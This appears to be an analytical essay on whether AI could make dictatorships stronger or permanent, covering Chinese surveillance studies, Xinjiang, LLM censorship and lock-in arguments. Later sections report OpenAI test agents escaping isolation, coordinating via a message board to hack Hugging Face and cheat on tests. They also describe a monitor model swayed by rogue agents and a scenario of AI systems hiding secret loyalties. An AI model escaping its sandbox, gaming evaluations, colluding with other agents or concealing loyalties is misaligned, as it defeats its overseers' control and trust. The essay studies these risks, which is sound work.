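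Many dictators lose power to their own insiders, so an adviser with no ambitions of its own would be valuable to a ruler. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, AI would shrink the winning coalition. The ruler in the earlier example needs 1,000 supporters out of a million possible ones. If AI did most of their work and he needed only ten, he could pay each a hundred times as much from the same budget. A defector's chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition would fall from one in a thousand to one in 100,000. The ten would have more reason to be loyal, but each would also be much harder to replace, and ten people can plot more easily than a thousand.

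An AI strategic adviser is the hardest of these instruments to assess. Amodei bases his case for its effectiveness on the general abilities he expects powerful AI to have, and nobody can run an experiment to test whether an AI would be a better strategist than Bismarck. The adviser would have to make good judgements about events that unfold over years and happen only once, so it would have little to learn from. If rival governments had similar advisers, much of the advantage might cancel out.

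Bad information would limit even a highly capable AI. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI that used the same reports would have made the same mistake. Sensors and satellites could correct some of these errors because they don't rely on officials to report honestly, but people would learn which measurements mattered and manipulate those.

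The ruler also has to want the truth. Advisers to dictators tend to say what the dictator wants to hear, because it is dangerous not to. Amodei lists sycophancy and deception among the behaviours developers have already seen in AI systems, and a dictator who punished unwelcome answers might well train his AI to flatter him. Administration looks like a more immediate use than grand strategy. Officials handle millions of similar cases, so a government can check the results and correct mistakes. Replacing clerks with AI would also remove people who might deliberately lose a dissident's file.

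### When the state no longer needs its citizens' work

These four instruments affect what a ruler can do to his people, but he still needs their work and taxes, which gives them bargaining power. People would lose this bargaining power too if AI and robots did most of the work.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the effects of AI to the resource curse. A government funded by oil needs its people less than one funded by their taxes, and it often invests less in them and listens to them less. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect across the whole economy. A state that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a selfish reason to build schools and hospitals. If machines bring in the money instead, the state loses that reason.

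In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that citizens could lose their influence without a coup or anyone planning it. States, companies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. That dependence weakens a little each time an AI system replaces a worker, soldier or official because it is cheaper or better, and each replacement might look sensible to the people who approve it. Amodei similarly thinks that democracies ultimately rest on an economy that cannot run without the population.

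AI could deprive strikers of most of their bargaining power without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. Suppose a government has 100 units of revenue a year, 90 from people's work and 10 from oil. A general strike threatens 90% of its income. If AI then brings in another 900 units, while people earn as much and pay as much tax as before, the same strike threatens only 9%.

Even if everyone kept a job, people's bargaining power could become very small, because it depends on their share of total output. This weakens a common reassurance about automation, which is that people could still find useful work even if AI were better at everything. The reassurance relies on the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which it would be most productive for AI to concentrate on what it does best and leave other work to people. Amodei doubts that this would hold if AI were thousands of times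 more productive than people, since the trouble of dealing with them might then exceed what they could offer.

A ruler who does not need his people has no particular reason to harm them. If the economy grew tenfold, he could feed and house everyone for a small part of his income, and he might do so to be popular or out of decency. The Gulf states look somewhat like this today. But people would depend on his goodwill, and if he or his successor changed his mind, the people would have little to bargain with.

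The main reply to this argument is that labour is only one source of power. People could own shares in AI companies, directly or through pension funds, and live off the returns. Courts could keep enforcing contracts and constitutions, and voters could keep removing governments. Competing companies, regional governments or branches of the military might each control enough AI to stop the others from taking over. The usual example is Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and stayed one, putting much of the revenue into a public fund. Political scientists still disagree about how often oil makes governments less democratic.

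However, property and law depend on enforcement. A share in an AI company is a claim that courts uphold and police enforce if necessary. If one person commands the police and they are machines, he can decide how much of that claim to honour. Powerful companies might not resist him. Amodei observes that AI datacentres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties technology companies' interests to the government's. He thinks this helps explain why the companies are reluctant to criticise the government. Norway also still needed Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army after it found oil, so it never faced the full problem of a state that doesn't need its people.

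The reply is therefore much stronger for a democracy that has independent courts, widely held property and more than one centre of power when automation arrives. Drago and Laine themselves want to spread AI among ordinary people and strengthen democratic institutions before people's labour loses its value. A totalitarian state has already abolished or captured these safeguards, so its need for its subjects' work may be one of the last constraints on its ruler. Automation could remove that constraint without the ruler having to overthrow any institution.

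## What has AI done for repression so far?

Governments have used AI for surveillance much more than for the other purposes on Amodei's list, so most of the evidence concerns cameras, police databases and software that analyzes text. Much of this evidence comes from China, where the police buy a lot of this technology and the finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts that researchers can study.

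### Facial recognition and protests in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then helps them prevent further unrest. The researchers compared the timing and location of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. About 28,000 of these contracts were between security agencies and companies that make facial recognition. For example, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system in 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people.

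Unrest led local security agencies to buy more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras. When unrest in a prefecture (typically a city and the surrounding countryside) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, their purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen beforehand, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

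Measuring whether the technology worked is harder. Police buy it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is unrelated to how much software the police already own. They used local weather, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture should have had. They then checked whether these conditions produced less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

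When police had a stock of facial recognition AI one standard deviation larger, conditions that favored protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. If those conditions would usually have led to four extra incidents, they led to three. When police had also bought cameras, the reduction was at least half, although cameras alone made no detectable difference. Facial recognition companies also sold AI to hospitals, schools and public banks, and those purchases had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the alternative explanation that competent local governments both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

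Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs. This is some of the best evidence that AI can already replace a few of a ruler's enforcers. But the departments still needed officers to interpret the results and go after the people the system identified.

The effect on unrest is less certain than the effect on purchases. In the simplest calculation, the reduction of a quarter only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance, though the result is stronger when the economists account for population. Weather alone was also a weak predictor of unrest, so the method depends heavily on events elsewhere in China. Under average conditions, places with more cameras and facial recognition had more unrest, presumably because police had bought the technology in response to trouble. The technology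 seems to have dampened surges of unrest, but that doesn't mean it made restless places calm.

Censorship could also distort counts that rely on news reports. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They claim that AI contributes to the government's power to coerce, not that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

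### What the contracts did for AI companies

Repression also helped the companies that supplied its technology. In the two years after winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

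Data is probably part of the explanation. A company that works for the police may get access to huge amounts of surveillance video, which it can use to train software for other customers. Contracts with other government agencies in the same places had a smaller effect, so having the state as a customer does not fully explain the benefit. Beraja and colleagues also did not find that companies without contracts suffered.

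This complicates Caplan's totalitarian dilemma, in which a sealed-off regime falls behind its rivals. In this industry, at least, repression seems to have made companies more innovative. Police buy AI to control unrest, their purchases help companies improve it, and the police can then buy the improved version.

However, this is only weak evidence against Caplan. These companies sold to private customers and traded with the rest of the world, unlike the industries of a sealed-off state. The economists also measured innovation by counting new software releases and major upgrades, which they acknowledge were generally small inventions rather than breakthroughs. A country could have many companies making slightly better cameras and still be unable to build the most advanced AI.

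### Selling surveillance abroad

If police contracts make Chinese companies more likely to export, other governments may be able to buy tools of repression that they could not develop themselves. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China had the most with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Among the hundred largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

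China's surveillance AI deals are split almost equally between mature democracies and autocracies and weak democracies combined. But mature democracies tend to be richer, and richer countries generally buy more advanced technology. After adjusting for this and comparing surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, Beraja and colleagues found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. They found no such pattern in American exports.

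The timing of the purchases suggests that some of these governments wanted surveillance AI to suppress unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. Mature democracies showed no such increase. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, but not more of China's other advanced technology.

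The evidence that these purchases keep regimes in power is much weaker. The quality of elections also declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but the economists think both may be part of a government's attempt to tighten control. Election quality also declined, though less clearly, in those that bought from the United States. Of the 21 countries that bought the most during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. With so few countries, chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

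The data also miss secret sales, because the economists found deals mainly through company announcements and news reports. American companies might be less willing to announce sales to dictators, although the results for China held up when the economists left the United States out of the comparison. A recorded deal doesn't show how the buyer used the technology. For example, a city might use cameras to manage traffic for years before anyone uses them to find protesters.

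### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, shows in more detail how a government can use such technology. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there. From late 2016, the government subjected them to mass detention and political indoctrination. Credible estimates suggest it held up to a million people in camps.

Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the main systems behind this campaign. The organisation obtained the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform and had Cure53, a German security company, reverse-engineer it. The investigators learned a great deal about the tasks officials received through the platform, but they could not log in or connect to the central system, so they learned much less about how it analysed the data.

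The platform gathered information from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones. It tracked people's phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored their use of electricity and petrol stations. Officials used the app to record each person's height, blood type, bank details, relatives, religious practices and political affiliation. They also recorded whether people used any of 51 internet tools the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp and software for getting around censorship.

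When the platform noticed something unusual, it sent an official to investigate. A person might attract attention by

- using a phone registered to somebody else
- consuming more electricity than normal
- leaving their registered area without police permission
- staying abroad too long
- being related to someone who had obtained a new phone number.

The official then visited or questioned the person, filled in a form and noted whether they seemed suspicious. The police could also use the results to restrict people's movements. Checkpoints received warnings about people on the platform's lists, so some people might be confined to their home district while others could travel freely.

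Most of these alerts did not need advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to consist of simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the platform flagged the driver for an official to investigate. The authorities advertised something more sophisticated. The central system may have included it, but there was little sign of it in the app.

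The system also used a lot of labour. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents. That is about one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, close to the Stasi's ratio in East Germany, although the officials may not all have served at the same time. One Xinjiang official complained that colleagues had worked so hard on the platform's tasks that their eyes were red. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and officials who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves.

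The platform had not replaced human enforcers, but it may have made them more effective and easier to control. A supervisor could see who had completed a visit and who was falling behind. A sympathetic official in a traditional police state might quietly ignore a neighbour. That could be harder in Xinjiang, where the platform might already have flagged the neighbour and the official would have to file a report.

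Xinjiang also supports the argument that a regime that rules by fear can tolerate a very inaccurate system. High electricity use is very weak evidence of terrorism. But the authorities' stated policy was that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and detainees had no right to a lawyer. Human Rights Watch concluded that catching terrorists did not seem to be the system's central goal. Many residents did not know which apps or websites were forbidden, so they had reason to avoid anything that might cause trouble.

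### Informers and organisation

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance depends above all on the Communist Party's organisation, which reaches into workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods. He thinks observers pay too much attention to the technology. Police, party officials and employers watch people on the government's lists of potential troublemakers, with help from informers. Pei estimates from local records that informers make up around 1% of the population, close to the share in East Germany.

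History largely supports Pei's view. The Party had ruled for more than sixty years before the purchases studied in *AI-tocracy* began, and it survived the protests of 1989 without facial recognition. Spreading surveillance across many organisations also helps stop any one secret police chief from becoming powerful enough to threaten the leader. A government with all of China's cameras but no comparable party would probably find them much less useful.

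The protests of November 2022 also suggest that technology alone does not prevent unrest in China. After a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, people there and in many other Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. In Shanghai, some called for Xi Jinping to step down. Cameras and phone tracking did not stop the protesters from gathering, although police later used phone data to find some of them. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks.

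Pei's argument is compatible with the results in *AI-tocracy*. Human organisation could explain most of the Party's control while facial recognition helps in particular places. In Xinjiang the government needed both. Hundreds of thousands of officials collected information and acted on it, and they used the platform to work out where to look.

His argument is strongest against the claim that AI already keeps dictators in power without much human help. It bears less on whether more capable AI could take over the work people now do. An informer is valuable because he understands who is joking, who has a grudge and who might lead a strike. Facial recognition doesn't help with any of this, but software that can interpret conversation might.

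### Language models as censors and clerks

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read and write text, so they could help states with work that has so far required human judgement. China already requires its public chatbots to respect "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test each model on questions it should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also answer nearly all of a separate set of questions, which discourages developers from making it avoid politics altogether.

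In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused under 3%. Some of the Chinese models' refusals could result from training on already censored text, but the official refusal tests make it likely that developers also deliberately make their models refuse.

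This kind of censorship is harder to notice than a blocked website, because people who get a bland, incomplete answer may not realize that the government is hiding something. Still, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre mostly stops people from learning about it, which Chinese censors already did quite well. It may not change what people think about the government.

Censors can also use language models to find forbidden posts. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently for training or testing a model that flags sensitive content. The examples included political satire and complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Older filters look for forbidden words, so people get around them with puns and allusions. A language model can recognise some of these because it responds to the meaning of the whole post. The leak did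 not reveal who had built the system, or whether anyone used it on a large scale. Better censorship might leave the government knowing less about what its citizens think.

AI developers have published some evidence about police and other security agencies. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor foreign social media for posts about protests over human rights in China. The users said they were sending reports to Chinese authorities. In October 2025, the company described another user who wanted help drafting a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. The user was not using ChatGPT to track anyone.

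A third case, which OpenAI reported in February 2026, fits Pei's argument well. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports about campaigns against critics abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff running thousands of fake accounts, so AI was helping a large organisation rather than replacing it.

These reports show interest in using language models for surveillance, but they are weak evidence of how common such use is. OpenAI sees only its own users, decides which cases to publish, and cannot always be sure whom a user works for. It also doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. A Chinese police force that takes security seriously would run a Chinese model on its own computers, where no foreign company could observe its use.

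### Similar systems in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies* to find out which features help governments act in authoritarian ways. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, using leaked documents, procurement records, audits and investigative journalism. They expected these features to vary significantly with the type of government, but found many of the same ones in democracies and autocracies.

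| System | Where it is used | What it does | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates | Officers often gave vague reasons for searches |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Police had wide discretion and followed inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for possible welfare fraud | The city ended the project after tests revealed bias |
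| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel's army | Recommends people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Flags people for investigation | Cameras had software to identify Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Lets metro passengers pay with their faces | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests |

Authorities often used data for purposes that had little to do with why they first collected it. Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying for the metro easier, and police then used it to find people who had protested. Some former protesters said that police had arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest was under way. Formal human checks also often did little in practice, as with the hurried reviews of Lavender's targets.

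None of this required highly capable AI. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism is already a risk and does not depend on AGI. They also think governments can prevent much of it through ordinary decisions about how they buy, test and connect AI systems.

However, systems with similar features are not necessarily equally dangerous. A database that police search carelessly is very different from one that helps send people to camps. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later research, so their study cannot show how well democratic safeguards work. They also chose only six systems and relied on sources in English.

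The cases of Amsterdam and Xinjiang suggest that the type of government still matters a great deal. Amsterdam let outsiders evaluate SlimmeCheck, found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often, and gave it up. Nobody in Xinjiang could have forced the police to do that. On the other hand, Flock Safety shows how a democracy could acquire much of the equipment for mass surveillance without deciding to. Its cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and many of the cameras belong to businesses and residents' associations. A future government that wanted to track its opponents could build on this network.

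### From this record to superintelligence

Better AI would probably make many of these systems more useful to a repressive government. Officials in Xinjiang had to investigate far too many alerts. A language model could compare someone's answers with their phone records, discard obvious mistakes and send officials only the most interesting cases. It could also check the officials' reports for signs that they were protecting people. Such models already exist, so this does not require godlike AI.

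It is much harder to say how large the effect could become. *AI-tocracy* estimated its reduction of a quarter from ordinary differences in how much facial recognition Chinese police owned, and nobody can extrapolate from those to a system thousands of times more capable. Further improvements might achieve less because the remaining dissidents would be careful people who leave their phones at home and trust only old friends. But further improvements could also achieve more, since some technologies, like the police cameras in that study, are useful only in combination with others.

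The studies also cover too short a period to support claims about permanent rule. The export data span 14 years and the Chinese data fewer than ten. Most of the governments were already in power when they bought the technology, and many would have stayed in power without it. Even a perfect study of these years could not show that AI would keep a regime in power after the death of its leader, a lost war or a quarrel among its generals.

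Above all, every government in this record still relied on large numbers of people who obeyed it. AI helped these governments find suspects and sometimes reduced the number of police recruits they needed, but people still made the arrests and guarded the camps. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect that Amodei fears, but does not show that it could go so far that a ruler no longer needs human enforcers. The clearest evidence for that would be a government that used machines to stay in power after its soldiers and police had refused to defend it.

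## Could a ruler rely on the machines, and could the regime outlast him?

A ruler who replaced his soldiers, police and advisers with machines would depend on the machines instead. They would have to give him accurate information about his country and carry out his orders. If he wanted his regime to outlast him, they would also have to keep following those orders after his death.

### What frightened people hide

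Dictators often know little about what their subjects think, because people who are afraid of the government don't tell it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how people publicly support what they privately dislike to avoid punishment or disapproval, which he calls preference falsification. This helps explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. Many East Germans wanted change, but each saw neighbours who seemed content.

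Revolutions would be hard to predict even if a ruler knew everyone's private opinions. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose approach Kuran applied to revolutions, gave the example of 100 people who will each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person will start alone, another needs one companion, another needs two, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, a difference an opinion poll could hardly detect, only the first person riots.

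The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) explain in *Spirals of Delusion* why autocrats might hope to use machine learning to find out what people think of their policies without letting them vote. But the three expect AI to reflect an autocrat's own beliefs back at him. If a state trains a censorship system on posts that its officials deleted, the system will find more of whatever those officials considered dangerous, which will seem to confirm that they were right. It may miss a grievance that nobody thought to ban, or that people were too scared to mention.

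The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this trade-off the digital dictator's dilemma. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he argues that more repression leaves less information in the data a state uses to train its AI, so the AI performs worse.

Suppose that 30% of people dislike the government and one in ten of them says so online. The government sees 3% of people complaining. If it then arrests enough critics that only one in a hundred of those who dislike it still complains, it sees 0.3%. Discontent seems to have fallen by 90%, although nobody has changed their mind. Collecting more posts doesn't help, because the share of complaints would be just as low in a billion posts as in a million. To correct for the silence, the government would need to know how many unhappy people are keeping quiet, which is what it was trying to find out.

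Yang tested his argument on ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he scored them with a political sensitivity model obtained from a Chinese social media company. He concluded that self-censorship and preference falsification can cripple an AI censorship system. In *Authoritarianism could poison AI*, Yang adds that better algorithms, more compute and more data would not be enough to solve this problem.

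Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describes a related difficulty, the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone. With a low threshold, the regime harasses many harmless people and provokes a backlash, while with a high one it misses real opponents. Lian doesn't think more data or better engineering will remove this tradeoff. But these improvements could make it much less severe, because a more accurate system makes fewer errors of both kinds. A regime that rules by fear can also choose a low threshold, as the authorities did in Xinjiang.

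### Could AI find out what people really think?

More capable AI might reduce the information problem by analyzing what people do in private. Most people are more careful about what they post than about what they buy, whom they visit or what they search for. A family that moves its savings abroad reveals something about its confidence in the government, whatever it says in public.

AI could also learn about dissent from countries where people express it freely. Yang notes in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable for AI that autocracies use for repression. Today's language models learn from text from all over the world, including many complaints about governments, so they might recognise discontent in a heavily censored country even with few local examples. This probably makes Yang's dilemma less severe than it was for older systems, although the models still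 couldn't detect discontent if people wrote nothing.

An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it would not share the fear that led officials to exaggerate harvests during the Great Leap Forward. But people would still run the AI. A minister whose region looked disloyal would have a motive to alter it before the ruler saw the results, so the ruler would need direct access to the AI and a way to know that nobody had tampered with it.

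Private behaviour is also ambiguous. The family might be moving its savings because a daughter is studying overseas. If people learn that the state treats such transfers as a sign of disloyalty, some will stop making them and others will hide them.

A badly informed regime may still be able to stop people from organising, but its ignorance can seriously harm its policies, for example if it misjudges a famine or a foreign enemy. Farrell and colleagues suggest in their essay's subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous". A ruler whose AI wrongly predicts that a neighbouring people would welcome his troops might start a war that a better-informed ruler would avoid.

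### Would the machines obey?

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. They got online anyway, set up a message board and divided the work. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests.

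No human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating. But they had read that the test also checked how they got it, so they kept breaking into systems in search of a way to pass. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

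Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused because of this, and another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says one cause of the incident was that agents adopted goals from one another. A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines because soldiers can talk each other into a mutiny may still face that risk if the machines exchange messages.

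It took OpenAI more than two months to understand what was happening. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and one team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access later that month. The people who responded to a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of those findings. They unintentionally wiped the board while repairing the affected system, and the tests resumed. The agents soon built another board, and OpenAI connected their activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July. OpenAI's staff could report problems without fearing prison, so information might travel even worse in a dictatorship.

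A ruler with millions of machine police could not watch them all himself, so he would need other machines to do it. The research nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) ran into a small version of this problem. Its three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The rogue agents' reasoning often swayed Sol's analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, called Sol "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

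These events are good evidence that a leading developer could not guarantee obedience in 2026, but much weaker evidence about states. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see what they could do, and the task was hacking. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had no malicious intent, and nothing suggests that they were aiming for political power. OpenAI also stopped them. A state might get more reliable behaviour from machines that did narrower jobs under tighter controls. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but this was a judgement about where events were heading rather than a measurement.

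A disobedient AI would not necessarily be better for the ruler's subjects. The agents went wrong by pursuing a goal too far, not by refusing to do something cruel. If a ruler told such a system to reduce protests to zero, it might lock up everyone who seemed likely to protest. It might also falsify the statistics, which would leave him with his old information problem.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of AI. He compares them to an autocratic country that cannot stop the wind from carrying pollution across its borders. The comparison is a bit loose, since a government can switch off a datacentre but not the wind. But Veitch points out that punishment does not deter autonomous AI. A dictator can shoot one disobedient soldier to frighten the rest, but he could only repair or shut down a disobedient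 machine. If he had dismissed his human soldiers, shutting the machines down would leave him without an army.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI might also disobey the ruler because it is secretly working for someone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the head of an AI developer could arrange this. He tells the AI systems that do the company's research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation does the same to its successors, and the army eventually buys one of them. The first step is the hardest, because human staff or other AI systems might notice. Once the systems doing the research are themselves secretly loyal, they will help to hide the loyalty.

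Nobody could easily give an AI a secret loyalty today. Researchers have trained AI systems to deceive their users, but Davidson and colleagues say the deception is basic and easy to discover, and the training takes a lot of technical work. They distinguish a secret loyalty from a simple backdoor, which makes an AI misbehave when it receives a particular input. A secretly loyal AI would have to serve its real master in situations he had not foreseen.

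They expect secret loyalties to become easier to create as AI does more of the work of developing AI, since fewer people would see that work. Inspectors would also improve, and could test a system in a huge range of situations, study its internal activity and search its training data for signs of tampering. It is unclear whether inspectors could keep up, especially if the developer had more capable AI or refused to show them everything.

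A dictator could threaten his engineers with prison, which a democratic government could not do. But he would be reluctant to let independent inspectors near his weapons, and frightened engineers might not report a colleague. A ruler who bought his AI from abroad would have to trust the seller as well.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised system cannot take over. Dictators have long divided their security forces for a similar reason. However, each supplier could then control part of the army, and a ruler who no longer had to fear his generals would instead have to stop the suppliers and their programmers from conspiring.

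Even a perfectly obedient AI would need a way to verify who was giving the orders. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems usually have less context than people and are easier to fool. A palace guard who knows the ruler might notice if he were giving orders under threat, but a weapons system that accepts orders from anyone with the right codes would also accept them from someone who stole the codes. The ruler could require a second person to approve important orders, but then he would need that person's cooperation, which the machines were meant to make unnecessary.

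### A successor that does not die

Even if a ruler solved these problems and his machines obeyed him until he died, a human heir might soften the regime, as Deng did after Mao. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead leave an AI in control of the army and the surveillance system, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after his death.

Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he acknowledged that this part of his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later provided one in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to spend millions of years, and perhaps trillions, pursuing almost any goals its founders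 chose. They claim only that this would be possible, which is much weaker than predicting it.

The founders would begin by storing their goals digitally. A written constitution leaves much undecided, and the people who wrote it are dead by the time most of the hard cases come up. With AGI, the founders could store an AI system that understood what they wanted and could answer questions about cases they had never considered. Engineers could copy this system exactly, which nobody can do with a loyal human successor.

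Digital files decay, but error correction can make the loss extremely small. Take an AI system with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stored as 16 trillion bits. Suppose that each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any given day. A single copy would pick up about 16 million errors a day. Now suppose there are nine copies in different places, and a computer compares them daily and restores each bit to the majority value. This fails only when at least five copies of the same bit flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

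126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸.

If the file is checked daily for a million years, the chance of even one lasting error anywhere in it is less than one in a million.

The calculation assumes that errors occur in each copy independently. Keeping the copies far apart makes this reasonable for fires and floods, but not for an enemy who attacks them all at once. Error correction also can't fix flaws in the original, so if the AI system misunderstood its founders from the start, all nine copies would preserve the misunderstanding.

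The institution also has to apply its goals to new situations. Human judges and party leaders grow old, and their successors may read the same texts differently. An AI system does not age, and if one seemed to have changed after years of work, other AI systems could run an untouched copy of the original and compare the two systems' answers.

An AI workforce would handle enforcement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030. They divide the computing power they expect the company to have, about 10²³ operations per second, by researchers' estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. This assumes that AI would use computing power as efficiently as the brain does. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, and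 that mass production might bring this below $1. Building robots that could match people at every physical task would still require significant technical progress.

### How permanent would it be?

An AI heir and AI enforcers would protect a regime from some dangers but do little about others. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, with half of that risk coming from its own people and half from foreign powers. Perfect machines might remove the domestic half. With the remaining 1% annual risk, the regime would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep its total annual risk below about one in 1.4 million.

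So the argument depends on other powers not intervening. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together and enable it to defend itself. If a dictator controlled only one country, Davidson and colleagues note, other states could prevent lock-in there, though they might sign non-interference treaties that themselves became permanent. Nuclear weapons could also deter an invasion, but deterrence would have to work indefinitely against rivals that were improving their own AI.

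The argument also assumes that engineers can make an AI hold the intended goals, which is its weakest assumption on present evidence. In 2026, OpenAI could not keep its agents within their instructions during a test. A ruler who wanted permanence would need far more capable systems to keep the intended goals for centuries, and he would have to get those goals right before he lost the ability to correct them. If engineers solved this problem, foreign intervention would probably become the biggest obstacle for any regime that did not dominate the world.

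The stored goals would become harder to apply as circumstances changed. This might start early in the enormous stretches of time that *AGI and Lock-in* considers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. For example, a communist ruler might tell his AI to preserve the rule of the working class. If robots then took over all the work, the AI would have to decide what the order meant when there were no workers.

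The AI would have to learn about this new world without changing its goals. In today's AI systems, knowledge and behaviour depend on the same parameters, so engineers can't lock the goals separately, and training a system on new facts may also change how it acts. Engineers could instead keep a copy with its original parameters and give it written notes about what had happened since its creation. But notes can also change behaviour, as the messages on the OpenAI agents' board did.

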